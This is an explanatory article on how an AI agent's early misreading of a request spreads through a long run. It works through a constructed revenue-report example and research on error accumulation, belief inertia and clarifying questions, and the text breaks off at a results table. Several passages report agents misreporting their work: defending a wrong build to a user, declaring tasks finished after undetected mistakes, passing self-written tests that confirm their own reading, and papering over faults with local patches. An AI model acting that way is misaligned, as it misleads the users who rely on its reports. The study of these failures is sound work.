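# How an early misreading spreads through a long AI agent run, and what catches it

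## What an early misreading is

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools, such as a terminal, a database or a web browser, and reading the results. People now give agents tasks that take dozens or hundreds of actions. An early misreading is a wrong interpretation of the user's request that the agent starts acting on near the beginning of such a task. The agent can do all its later work carefully and still answer a question the user did not ask.

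In a constructed example, an employee of a retail firm asks an agent on 12 May for "revenue by region for the last quarter". The firm's fiscal year starts in February, so everyone in the office takes the last quarter to mean February to April. The agent uses the last calendar quarter, January to March. At step 1 it lists the tables in the firm's database. A step is one turn of the agent, consisting of some reasoning, one action and the environment's response. At step 3 it writes the period into its working notes. In steps 4 to 11 it queries the orders and matches each one to a region. By step 20 it has removed duplicates, subtracted refunds and converted foreign sales into one currency, and it makes charts until step 27. It then writes and runs tests to check that the regions sum to the company total, that no order falls outside the period and that no order counts twice. All the tests pass.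 At step 40 it delivers a one-page summary that includes a comment on a weak January in the north.

The whole sequence of steps is a run, and research papers usually call its record a trajectory. Two of the three months are correct, so the figures look roughly as the employee expects.

The harness, the software around the model, supplies the database connection, the standing instructions and the file of notes. The model chooses each step from its context, the text it can see at that moment, including its own earlier output. At step 3, the employee's sentence is almost the only text about dates in the context. By step 30, that sentence still appears once, but "January to March" appears in the notes, queries, column headings, file names and chart titles. The database also has a table with the firm's fiscal calendar. The agent saw the table's name at step 1 but never opened it, because a revenue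 query for January to March does not need it.

### Errors that resemble a misreading

Several other faults can also produce a wrong revenue table, and they call for different remedies.

| Kind of error | How it would look in the revenue run | What tends to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading of the request | The agent takes "last quarter" as January to March | Someone who knows the firm's quarters compares the period with the request |
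| False belief about the environment | The agent assumes that the orders table includes online sales, which the firm stores elsewhere | A look at the database |
| Slip in carrying out a correct plan | The period is February to April, but a faulty query drops orders without a region code | The regions no longer sum to the total |
| Drift from a goal first understood correctly | The agent starts on regional revenue, becomes absorbed in discounts and delivers a report on pricing | A comparison of late steps with early ones |

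Published counts often combine misreadings with false beliefs about the environment. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs of command-line agents built on seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For each run they marked the decisive error, the one that in hindsight determined the failure. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was what they call a false premise, in which the agent acts on an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. This category includes misreadings but also mistaken beliefs about files, permissions and directories, so the figure is not an estimate of how often agents misread requests.

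Their example of a silent failure, a run that goes wrong with no visible sign, is a mistake about the environment. At step 2 an agent tried to move into a code repository. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong directory. At step 23 the version-control program could not commit the work because there was no repository there. A later command could expose this mistake because it was about the environment. In the revenue run, the employee meant April, but no command will return an error when the agent uses a different month.

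*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable test for slips, which is whether the plan itself is right. If the plan is right and the agent departs from it, the paper labels the failure one of adherence. If the agent misinterprets the user's goal or constraints and plans accordingly, the label is intent–plan misalignment. By the paper's percentages, that second label fits about 13 of the 170 annotated failed runs. Six of those come from 39 failures in a simulated retail service desk, and none from 42 failures in a system whose agents follow a written troubleshooting guide, where there is presumably less to interpret. The boundary is not quite clean, because the paper elsewhere defines the same label as a wrong plan drawn from a correctly understood intent, which would include ordinary planning mistakes.

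The share is much higher in real use. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted 16,118 episodes from 20,574 coding sessions in which a developer visibly corrected an agent or pushed back. They labelled 27% as misread intent, 12% as a wrong diagnosis of the project and 18% as faulty implementation of the right task (an episode can carry more than one label). Part of the gap is probably because benchmark authors write out their tasks in advance, while in 44% of the misread episodes the developer had left something important open and the agent had filled it in with something plausible. For example, one developer asked whether a page could paginate and got infinite scroll. The count includes only misreadings that a developer noticed and complained about, so it leaves out the ones most like the revenue run.

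Drift differs from an early misreading in that a drifting run starts out correct. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift in language model agents, defines drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal its instructions set. In a drifting run, a reviewer can find the mismatch by comparing step 35 with step 5. In the revenue run, those steps agree, so the same comparison would not reveal the misreading.

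An agent's ability to resist drifting from its goal doesn't seem to help much once an error is in its record. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested recent agents in a simulated stock-trading task where the goal was to maximise profit, and they mostly held to it under pressure. When the experimenters started the same agents from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued the drift. The study involved competing goals, not ambiguous requests, so it is only suggestive here. But an agent that misread its task at step 3 is in a similar position at step 4, except that the faulty record is its own.

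### Why coherence hides the error

Most errors in a run create an inconsistency. A malformed query returns an error message, for example, and a miscounted list doesn't match the next listing. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) examined 50 failed runs and found 331 local errors besides the one that caused each run to fail. The agents later repaired 205 of those 331.

A misreading gives the agent very little of this. At steps 28 to 35, the agent tests that the regions sum to the total, which is true of any three months, so the test would pass for any reading of "last quarter". It also tests that no order falls outside the period, but takes the period's dates from the note at step 3. These are self-checks, tests that an agent designs and runs on its own work, and here they check whether the work is consistent with the reading, not whether the reading is correct. *The Long-Horizon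 Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern in its catalogue of failures in long tasks. Later steps reuse early artefacts as if they were correct, and the output is "internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong". In one of its database examples, which is similar to the fiscal quarter case, an agent asked to show churned users counts everyone who has not logged in for 30 days, although the organisation has its own definition of churn.

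The agent can also treat its own work, based on the misreading, as evidence that the misreading is correct. In the pagination episode, the developer saw infinite scroll and asked how to get to the next page. The agent checked the code it had written and replied that the page already had pagination.

Checking what the agent did, rather than what it reports, does not solve the problem either. Engineering guidance from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Checking the outcome catches false claims of success, but in the revenue run the table exists and every number in it is right for the months it covers.

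So only someone who compares the output with the request can see the fault. Zhao and colleagues make a related distinction between self-revealing failures, which show in the agent's behaviour, and specification-relative ones, which an observer can recognise only by checking the requirement they violate. They had a separate model read the opening part of each run and judge whether it was already beyond recovery. This monitor caught 15% of the runs with a false premise when it was given only the task's name, and 32% when it was also given the core requirements. For errors that the environment caused, adding the requirements raised the figure only from 38% to 42%.

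The monitor missed about two thirds of the false premises even when it had the requirements. The revenue example suggests one reason a reader with the requirements would still miss some misreadings. Rereading "the last quarter" shows that the phrase is ambiguous, but to know which quarter the employee meant, the reader also needs the firm's calendar or experience working there.

The same difficulty affects automated diagnosis. The system that Qi and colleagues built accepts an error only if it can quote both the agent's wrong commitment and the text it violates, which is a sensible guard against invented errors. In the revenue run, it could quote "1 January to 31 March" and "the last quarter", but these do not contradict each other. The agent's dates contradict the fiscal calendar, which never entered the record.

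### Why unwinding costs more than a bug fix

Someone can fix an ordinary bug by changing the faulty line and rerunning the tests, but fixing an early misreading also means finding the later work that depended on it. Suppose the employee notices at step 40 that April is missing. Changing the dates in the query takes a moment, but the agent based later choices on January to March. It picked exchange rates for those months and set its rule for spotting duplicates after looking at those orders. April may contain a region code that the cleaning step doesn't handle. The remark about a weak January has to go, along with any advice based on it. The date test used to pass but now fails because the query is right. Someone has to check about 37 steps to find which ones depended on the period, because the agent kept no list.

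The agent can also make its repairs in the wrong place. If the employee writes only that the numbers look off, the agent will probably recheck the cleaning and the currency conversion, and it could spend a long time there. In 24% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent recognised that something was wrong but misdiagnosed the cause and kept repairing the wrong thing. Those runs account for 39% of all the steps agents took after lock-in, the point after which the annotators observed no recovery.

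The harm varies a great deal, however. If the agent has kept the period as a single setting and nobody has acted on the summary, a rerun may take minutes. Tang and colleagues judged that 90.5% of their episodes took effort from the developer and reduced their trust without damaging any system, and only 11 of the 16,118 did damage that was hard to reverse. In these sessions, a developer was present and objecting. An agent that nobody is watching has longer to build on its mistake, and its results may reach other people before anyone notices.

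### A reported case

A developer's blog post of 21 May 2026, *Why AI Coding Agents Lose the Plot*, describes a case close to the revenue run but on a larger scale. The project took about 300 conversation turns and produced more than 50 files and over 1,000 passing tests, but the verdict on the finished system was "you built the wrong thing". The developer had asked the agent to deploy "the full pipeline", meaning the machine-learning applications and the infrastructure they run on, but the agent deployed only the infrastructure. According to the post, the misreading of "pipeline" spread through 15 files over 168 turns before anyone noticed.

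According to the post, the agent encounters an ambiguity, picks an interpretation, writes it into code, and later reads that code as established fact. The developer argues that nothing inside the project could then show the guess to be wrong.

This is one person's report, without logs, and a single project is weak evidence for its broader claim that such failures are built into the architecture of these systems. The post also contains two accounts of what looks like the same error. In the first, the agent misread the request by guessing once at an ambiguous word. The second is closer to drift: the request gradually lost its meaning as the agent paraphrased it from specification to design to code, and the loss went unnoticed for 170 turns. A question at the outset might have caught the guess, but it could not have prevented the gradual loss, because the agent understood the request at first.

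Choosing a remedy therefore means deciding when to check the agent's reading of the request, and who should check it. In the revenue run, the agent could ask the employee before step 4 which months she means. It could instead go ahead, provided that it can return to step 3 with little extra work if she objects. It could also reread her original request at intervals without relying on its notes, or a checker that has never seen those notes could work out the period independently. The best choice depends on how early in a run the decisive error usually occurs and how many resources a check uses, and researchers disagree about both.

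## How a wrong reading spreads from step to step

A misreading spreads because each step of a run builds on what earlier steps left behind, so the agent can write a guess into a file at one step and treat it as fact at the next. It then interprets new results as if the guess were true, and when something looks wrong, it repairs that part rather than the guess.

The evidence for this sequence is uneven. Researchers have tested fairly directly how models treat their own earlier statements and how they take in contrary observations, though mostly with small models in simple settings. The evidence for the rest of the sequence comes from catalogues of failed runs and one large collection of runs in which people labelled individual steps.

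### From an ambiguous phrase to an established fact

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang and colleagues describe two ways a run can start from a wrong reading. Sometimes the instruction is unclear. In one example, a user asks an agent to change file permissions "except those of mine", and the agent misunderstands the condition and applies the change to everything. In other cases the instruction is clear enough, but the agent follows the main action and misses a qualifier. For instance, a robot told to put a block in the "mismatching" bowl puts it in the bowl of the same colour. Both actions are valid, so the environment carries them out and returns no error.

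Their experiments cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately kept ambiguity out. They lengthened short tasks, either by adding steps that every solution required or by joining several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models in a web browser, an operating system, a database and a robot simulator. They checked that the short versions were solvable, and for the web and operating-system tasks kept only those that GPT-5-mini had solved every time, so that a fall in success would reflect length and not an unclear request. The paper is therefore better evidence on what happens after an error than on where misreadings come from.

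Wang and colleagues call the later reuse of a flawed early artefact "history error accumulation". The flaw can sit in an intermediate table, a stored copy of a database's structure, a half-finished code edit, a plan or a retrieved document. In their database example, an agent builds an intermediate table early on and forgets the filter that removes deleted records. Every later analysis reads from that table, so all the totals come out too high. Wang and colleagues mark such failures as rare in short tasks, which makes sense, because a short task has few later steps that could reuse a flawed artefact.

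An agent also loses information when it writes down its reading of an ambiguous request. A column heading or a date range in a query records only the meaning the agent picked, so unless the agent adds a comment saying that it guessed, later steps have no sign that the request could have meant something else. Tool output has the same problem. If the agent queries a table that it built itself at step 5, the result usually looks just like one from the organisation's own records.

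Models also tend to build on their own statements even when they could recognise them as false. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered a question wrongly and then defended the answer with false claims, although ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured the effect from claim to claim in long factual answers by Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A claim was more likely to be unsupported if the one before it was, by a factor of 1.28 to 2.85 that grew with model size.

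Some of that comes from ignorance. A model that knows nothing about a topic will make many unsupported claims in a row, even if none of them causes the next. When the researchers kept only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, so that the model evidently knew something about the topic, the factor fell to between 1.08 and 1.71, still above 1. The factor's growth with model size is harder to interpret for agents. The largest model tested is small by current standards, and because the factor is a ratio, it can also rise when larger models make fewer errors after a correct claim.

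### Why new evidence may not dislodge the reading

A wrong reading does more damage when the agent keeps it despite evidence against it. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household with tasks such as putting a clean apple in the fridge. In their opening example, an agent sees a knife on the countertop, writes that it still needs to find a knife, and goes to search for one. They collected 100 such cases, in which the agent's reasoning ignored the observation it had just received.

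To find out what the agent "believed" at a given moment, they added a yes-or-no question to the record of the run, such as whether the key was in the box, and read off the model's scores for the two answers. Let s be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The question alone may tilt the model towards one answer, so they subtracted the value of s that the model gave with no record in front of it. They then multiplied by y, which is +1 if the true answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no":

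belief value = y × (s with the record − s without it)

A positive value means the model leans towards the truth, and a negative one means it leans away from it. In a check of the method on 100 sampled cases, the answers matched what the agents wrote in their next piece of reasoning 96% of the time when that reasoning implied "no" and 92% of the time when it implied "yes".

The researchers took this measurement before the agent acted, after it had acted but before it saw the result, and after it saw the result. Before the action, the value was close to zero, so the agent had no strong view. Once it had acted, it leaned strongly towards a wrong answer. The result pulled it back a little, but it stayed on the wrong side. In these cases, the agent had more or less settled the question by acting, before any evidence arrived. The researchers call this belief inertia.

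The paper tests two alternative explanations. To check whether the observation was getting lost in a long record, the researchers cut the record down to the last two turns, which left the observation in plain view. The same behaviour still appeared in 95% of the cases. To check whether the agents were incapable of the tasks, the researchers added a correct description of the household to the record. The belief values turned positive and the agents succeeded much more often.

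It is unclear how far this applies to the agents people use at work. The researchers picked the 100 cases because the agent had ignored something, so the results show what neglect looks like but not how common it is. The trained agents in the paper run on models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, and an expert needs only about eight turns to finish an ALFWorld task. The paper's remedy is to make the agent predict the result of an action, compare the prediction with what it sees, and then rewrite its stated beliefs. This raised success by about 10 percentage points on average in the small models trained to do it, and by about 3 points when the researchers only prompted the much larger DeepSeek V3.2. Larger models may have less inertia to remove, or training may just work better than prompting, which is the researchers' interpretation.

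Work on reasoning without tools points the same way. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, start from a principle of rational belief: you should not be able to predict the direction in which you will change your mind. If you could, you should have changed it already. They had a second model rate how strongly a model believed something at the start of its reasoning and again at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1, and fitted a line to the results:

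change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero for a rational reasoner. With a slope of 0.1, a model that starts at 0.8 will on average move 0.06 further upwards than one that starts at 0.2, whatever the evidence. The tests covered forecasting questions, opinions from a forum where people invite counterarguments, and decisions to accept or reject conference papers. Positive slopes were widespread across models and prompts. Where the right answer later became known, steeper slopes were associated with less accurate forecasts.

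More recently, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found the opposite. It applied the same score to models that choose batches of experiments over a campaign, and also measured whether their beliefs move more than the fall in uncertainty justifies. It concluded that the belief dynamics "rule out entrenchment". Most of the model's initial belief seems to disappear in the first update, and later updates are better calibrated. The study tracks beliefs about each experimental factor separately, so it would miss a fixed idea about how two factors combine, but that doesn't seem enough to explain the difference.

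The type of evidence probably explains more of it. In He and colleagues' tests, much of a model's evidence was its own chain of reasoning or a debate with a copy of itself. In an experimental campaign, each round produces measurements that bear directly on the model's guesses. If that difference is the explanation, an agent that has misread its task is closer to the models in He and colleagues' tests. Its queries return plenty of data, but the data concern the question it thinks the user asked. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* reports that agents in long runs tend to take such output as confirmation.

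An agent also cannot revise a reading that it never treated as open to doubt. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) examined the order in which research agents proposed hypotheses, ran tests and collected evidence. A planning-style agent always followed a hypothesis with a test, and often went on to collect evidence, but then moved on to further hypotheses or tests without ever stating a belief and updating it. The paper proposes a protocol in which the agent records its confidence in each hypothesis and ties every change to a piece of evidence. Even under the protocol, no hypothesis that started with confidence above 0.7 was overturned. The agents may have been confident only when they had good reason to be, or they may have been reluctant to give up a strong opinion; the result fits both explanations. The protocol also covers only what an agent writes down as a hypothesis, and agents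 seldom write down their understanding of the request in that form.

### Repairs that leave the reading alone

If something in the run eventually looks odd, several files usually already depend on the misreading. Wang and colleagues report that agents increasingly make "patchy" local edits instead of rechecking their assumptions from the start. For example, an agent whose totals look too high might add a correction to the final report and leave the faulty table unchanged.

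The most detailed data on this come from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2,518 runs. These include 1,851 tasks in a computer terminal (labelled "computer use" in the paper), averaging 33 steps; 565 repairs to real software projects, averaging 28; and 102 analyses of biological data, averaging 10. The longest runs reach 200 steps. The terminal and software agents used models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Stronger models are now available, so current agents may well make fewer mistakes.

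A step counts as an error in this collection only if it is a decision that changes something (reading a file doesn't count), is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. The first mistake is the earliest such step. Two annotators looked for it independently in every run, and a third settled disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was, which is good for this kind of judgement. For the software and terminal runs, the researchers also checked the step-by-step labels they had taken from earlier datasets.

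The preprint is unfinished, however. It has placeholders for references, a figure and some results, and its introduction gives the number of runs as 2,620 rather than 2,518. Its discussion section describes the findings on recovery, self-detection and differences between domains as "directional" because they rest on smaller samples. The broad pattern in the figures below is probably right, but the exact values may be unreliable.

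Two language models then sorted 6,967 mistakes by type and classified each as either new or a consequence of an earlier one. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeats of something that had already failed, make up 45% of all mistakes but 24% of first mistakes. The models attributed about two thirds of these faulty actions to earlier mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors make up 35% of all mistakes but 46% of first mistakes. So the mistakes that are easiest to see, such as rejected commands, are often not where the trouble started, which may help explain the misdirected repairs that Zhao and colleagues found.

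This gets worse as a run goes on. Fresh faults made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run, 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last. The judges agreed only moderately on which mistakes were fresh (0.64 on the same scale), but both found the decline.

### Recovery depends on feedback

After a first mistake, the agent failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs. In 38.5% it never noticed the mistake, and in 72.6% it carried on regardless, either taking new actions or declaring the task finished. Agents that did notice had usually just received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in about one run in seven.

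Software agents still solved the task in 72% of the runs in which they made a mistake, but terminal agents did so in only 19%. Roughly three quarters of the runs with a mistake are terminal runs, so the overall figure of 69.5% mostly reflects the terminal runs.

The software agents' reasoning overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases, while terminal agents usually spotted theirs. But noticing by itself made almost no difference to recovery. Software agents recovered in 76% of cases whether they noticed or not, and terminal agents in 18% of cases when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference in recovery between the two groups to feedback from the environment. In a software project, a failing test or error trace shows the agent that something is broken, and a passing test confirms that a fix worked, even if the agent never understood its mistake. In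 a terminal, the agent may know that something is wrong but have no reliable way to tell whether its next attempt is better.

The explanation is plausible, but the data do not rule out others. Nobody removed the software agents' tests to see whether recovery fell, and the terminal tasks may be harder. A project's existing tests may expose a wrong reading, but checks the agent writes itself are based on the same misreading, as in the revenue run. The 72% is therefore likely too high for misreadings.

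The collection probably contains few misreadings anyway. The researchers' list of error types, drawn up before the analysis, includes guessing at an ambiguous instruction instead of asking, but the judges found no cases of this among the 6,967 mistakes. This is consistent with the use of benchmark tasks, which are less ambiguous than the requests developers make in practice. The list also includes misreading the goal, but the two judges agreed so poorly on individual error types (0.30) that the paper draws no conclusions about them.

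### How errors cluster

The step labels can also be used to measure how much more likely an error is after another error. In the software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time if the previous step was correct, and 40.4% of the time if the previous step was wrong. The paper gives the ratio as 13.7.

Suppose, as a simplification, that only the previous step matters, so that a run moves back and forth between two states, correct and wrong. Over a long run, it must enter the wrong state as often as it leaves it. If p is the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, q the chance of a wrong step after a wrong one, and w the overall share of wrong steps, then

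(1 − w) × p = w × (1 − q), which gives w = p / (p + 1 − q)

Under the simple model, the share of software steps that are wrong is 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.596), or about 4.8%. The agent leaves the wrong state with probability 0.596 at each step, so a streak of wrong steps lasts 1 / 0.596, or about 1.7 steps, on average. Rahman and colleagues marked 737 of 17,117 software steps as wrong, or 4.3%, which is not far from the model's 4.8%. The model is about as accurate for the terminal runs.

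| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong step after a correct one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Share of wrong steps, from the two-state model | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of wrong steps, from the labels | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Average streak of wrong steps, from the model | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |

If errors were independent but had the same overall rate of 4.8%, a wrong step would be no more likely after another wrong step, and the average streak would be 1.05 steps. More runs would also contain errors. A 30-step run would have a 23% chance of having none (0.952 to the power of 30), compared with 40% in the two-state model (0.97 to the power of 30). Clustering therefore reduces the number of runs with errors, but those runs contain more errors on average.

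The actual software runs average about 30 steps, and 54% of them had no labelled errors, which is more than either calculation predicts. Part of the gap comes from differences in run length, since short runs are more likely to be clean. Another part probably comes from harder tasks and weaker agents, which lead to many errors throughout certain runs. This makes the ratio of 13.7 harder to interpret, because two consecutive wrong steps may both result from a hard task, without one causing the other. *Reliability Scales Inversely* faced the same problem with topics that a model knows nothing about, and its ratios fell considerably once it controlled for them. Rahman and colleagues split their ratio by domain but do not control for task difficulty, so 13.7 is best read as an upper estimate of how much one error contributes to the next.

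### Why step labels understate a misreading

A streak of 1.7 steps is consistent with the paper's claim that an early error carries through to the end of the run, because annotators judge each step by what the agent knew when it took it. Once an agent has misread a request, the steps that competently carry out the misreading are reasonable. Annotators therefore label them "correct" and the streak ends, even though everything the agent produces from then on answers the wrong question.

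In the revenue run, the annotators might mark only step 3, where the agent wrote down the wrong quarter. That would be one wrong step out of 40, or 2.5%, a lower rate than in the average software run in the collection, even though the revenue run's entire output is unusable. They might not mark even step 3, because the rule excludes hindsight and an agent that hadn't opened the fiscal calendar could reasonably think that a quarter starts in January. The failed run would then have no steps marked wrong.

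In 588 of the collection's runs, 43% of all the failures, the annotators found no first mistake. The first mistake is the earliest wrong step, so these runs have no step labeled "wrong". The paper describes them as failures that build up gradually from several weak decisions, and many of them may be. But a run that failed because the agent made a reasonable guess about an unclear request would be in the same group, and the paper does not report how many of the 588 failed that way.

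Failed runs with no wrong steps also raise the figure for silent endings, because they always end on a step that looks correct. Rahman and colleagues report that 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs ended this way (a figure caption gives 83.5%). Runs with no wrong steps make up half of the software failures and 43% of the terminal ones. Without them, roughly two in five software failures and nearly four in five terminal failures still ended on a correct-looking step. These shares are more informative because they count runs in which annotators found an error but the ending gave no sign of it.

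The decline in fresh faults from 58% to 39% has a similar limitation. The judges classified only the steps that the annotators had already marked as wrong. A botched repair at step 30 caused by a misreading at step 3 counts as an inherited error, but a flawless chart of the wrong three months does not count as an error. The share of late work that rests on an early mistake could therefore be much higher than these figures suggest. The researchers also used these labels to score the models they tested, and in one case trained, to find the first mistake in a run, so the same limitation applies to those results.

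## The view that the task's meaning should be settled before work starts

If an agent starts with the right reading of its task, there is no misreading to find or undo later. In the revenue run, the agent could have asked at step 1 whether "the last quarter" meant January to March or the firm's own last quarter. The employee could have replied in a few words. The queries, exchange rates, tests and summary would then all have used the right dates, and the notes and column headings would have reinforced them.

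Asking first can save a lot of work. Correcting the revenue run at step 40 meant checking about 37 steps. If asking takes as much effort as one step, it is worthwhile when the chance of a misreading is above 1 in 37, or about 3%. If interrupting a person counts as ten steps of effort, the threshold rises to 27%, which is still low for a phrase with two common meanings.

The argument is strongest when the agent is building something new. In an existing code repository, a clarification usually affects one patch or some local behaviour. *ICAE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole projects, points out that a missing requirement in such a project can affect its architecture, public interfaces, dependencies and testing.

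### What an answer is worth at different points in a run

The main evidence on timing comes from *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). It opens with an example nearly the same as the revenue run, in which an agent works on a quarterly report for 30 actions before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters.

They used 84 variants of existing benchmark tasks, each with some necessary information removed. The missing information was of four kinds:

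- the goal, meaning what the agent should deliver, such as a CSV file
- the input, meaning which data to use
- a constraint, meaning a rule or limit on the work
- the context, meaning background knowledge that the user takes for granted

The variants included 36 short tool-use tasks from MCP-Atlas, 30 office tasks in a simulated firm called TheAgentCompany, and 18 code repairs from SWE-Bench Pro.

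The researchers first gave each model the complete request three times and took the average number of actions as the length of the run. They then gave it the incomplete request and inserted a message from the user at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that length. The message supplied the missing information casually, as in "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agent could not ask questions. In two other conditions, it either had the complete request from the start or never received the missing information.

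Each model attempted every condition three times, for a total of 6,048 runs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did all three sets of tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 did only MCP-Atlas. The score is the share of cases where at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks and missing information | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
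| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
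| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

According to the abstract, clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run, clarifying the input keeps its value until about 50%, and clarifying anything past the middle leaves the agent worse off than never asking.

The researchers explain the differences by how quickly an agent commits itself. Let C(t) be the share of the actions up to time t that depend on the missing information. The value of learning it at time t is then limited:

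value at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

A goal shapes almost every action, so C rises quickly. An input affects only the steps that use it, and the agent may find the right source by exploring. An agent that doesn't know about a constraint may break it many times, and repairing the damage can take more work than the information is worth.

The inequality assumes that the agent cannot undo what it has done. By step 20 of the revenue run, 18 of the 20 steps depend on the period, so a correction at that point could recover at most a tenth of the original value. But that limit does not hold if the period is a single setting, so the value of a late answer depends partly on how the agent organised its work.

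The results show the same dependence. The steep fall in the value of goal clarification comes from MCP-Atlas, where runs last 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point is the first or second action. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal at the 90% point succeeded in 71% of cases, against 46% for those that never learned it. This may be because a coding agent can rewrite its patch. However, some of these repairs took only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment in those runs. This makes the curve look flatter than it would for long repairs alone.

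The claimed contrast between goals and inputs is hard to find in the table. On MCP-Atlas, clarifying either one loses about three quarters of its early benefit between the 10% and 30% marks. On SWE-Bench Pro, goal clarification keeps more of its benefit to the end than input clarification does, which is the opposite of the claim.

The claim about asking past the middle of a run has even less support. On SWE-Bench Pro, late information about the goal, inputs or constraints was always better than none. On MCP-Atlas, the clearest drop came when the agent got inputs 90% of the way through the run. The score fell from 0.33 to 0.25, a difference of about two cases out of 28. The body of the paper contradicts the abstract, concluding that earlier is better but that there is "no sharp cutoff". The benefits were statistically significant only when the agent learned the goal or constraint within the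 first 30% of the run, on tasks that fail without that information.

There are other reasons to be cautious. The paper counts 88 pairs of task and model for SWE-Bench Pro, but 18 tasks and three models make only 54, so it probably counts a task twice when two kinds of information were missing. The researchers also argue that timing effects depend on the task, not the model, because different models' results correlate strongly. But the correlation could mean that the same tasks are hard for every model, and it is highest on TheAgentCompany, where timing made almost no difference.

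It is also unclear which curve applies to the revenue run. The researchers' message templates classify time periods as constraints, not goals. On MCP-Atlas, the constraint results are uninformative because agents did no better with the constraint than without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the benefit declines slowly. So the experiment supports asking early, but does not show that the employee's answer would have been useless after step 4.

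### Whether agents ask

The timing experiment gave the agent the missing information, so it measured the value of an answer, not whether the agent would have asked for it. Gulati and colleagues studied that question in 300 office-task sessions. They gave agents a tool for asking the user and warned them that the task might lack critical information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. One of GPT-5.2's questions was whether to use the first quarter of the fiscal year or the calendar year, so a model can detect this kind of ambiguity.

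Asking more questions was not associated with a higher completion rate. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions and Claude 11%, although the models differ in other ways that could explain the gap.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, separated three abilities: noticing that information is missing, asking for it, and using the answer. GPT-4o shortened 500 software bug reports, leaving out details such as error messages. An agent received the full report, the short report, or the short report with a simulated user who knew the full one. The models tested as agents were Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder.

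When the prompt required agents to ask questions, every model fixed significantly more bugs than with the short report alone, up to 74% more. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, and Llama 3.1 reached 54%. The simulated user could also tell agents which files needed changing, which a person reporting a bug often couldn't do.

The agents were much worse at noticing that they needed to ask. They received full and short reports at random and chose whether to ask, so an agent that never asked would make the right choice half the time.

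| Model | Correct decisions, mild prompt | Correct decisions, strongest prompt | Short reports missed, strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 89% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 76% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 63% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 51% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 52% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 100% |

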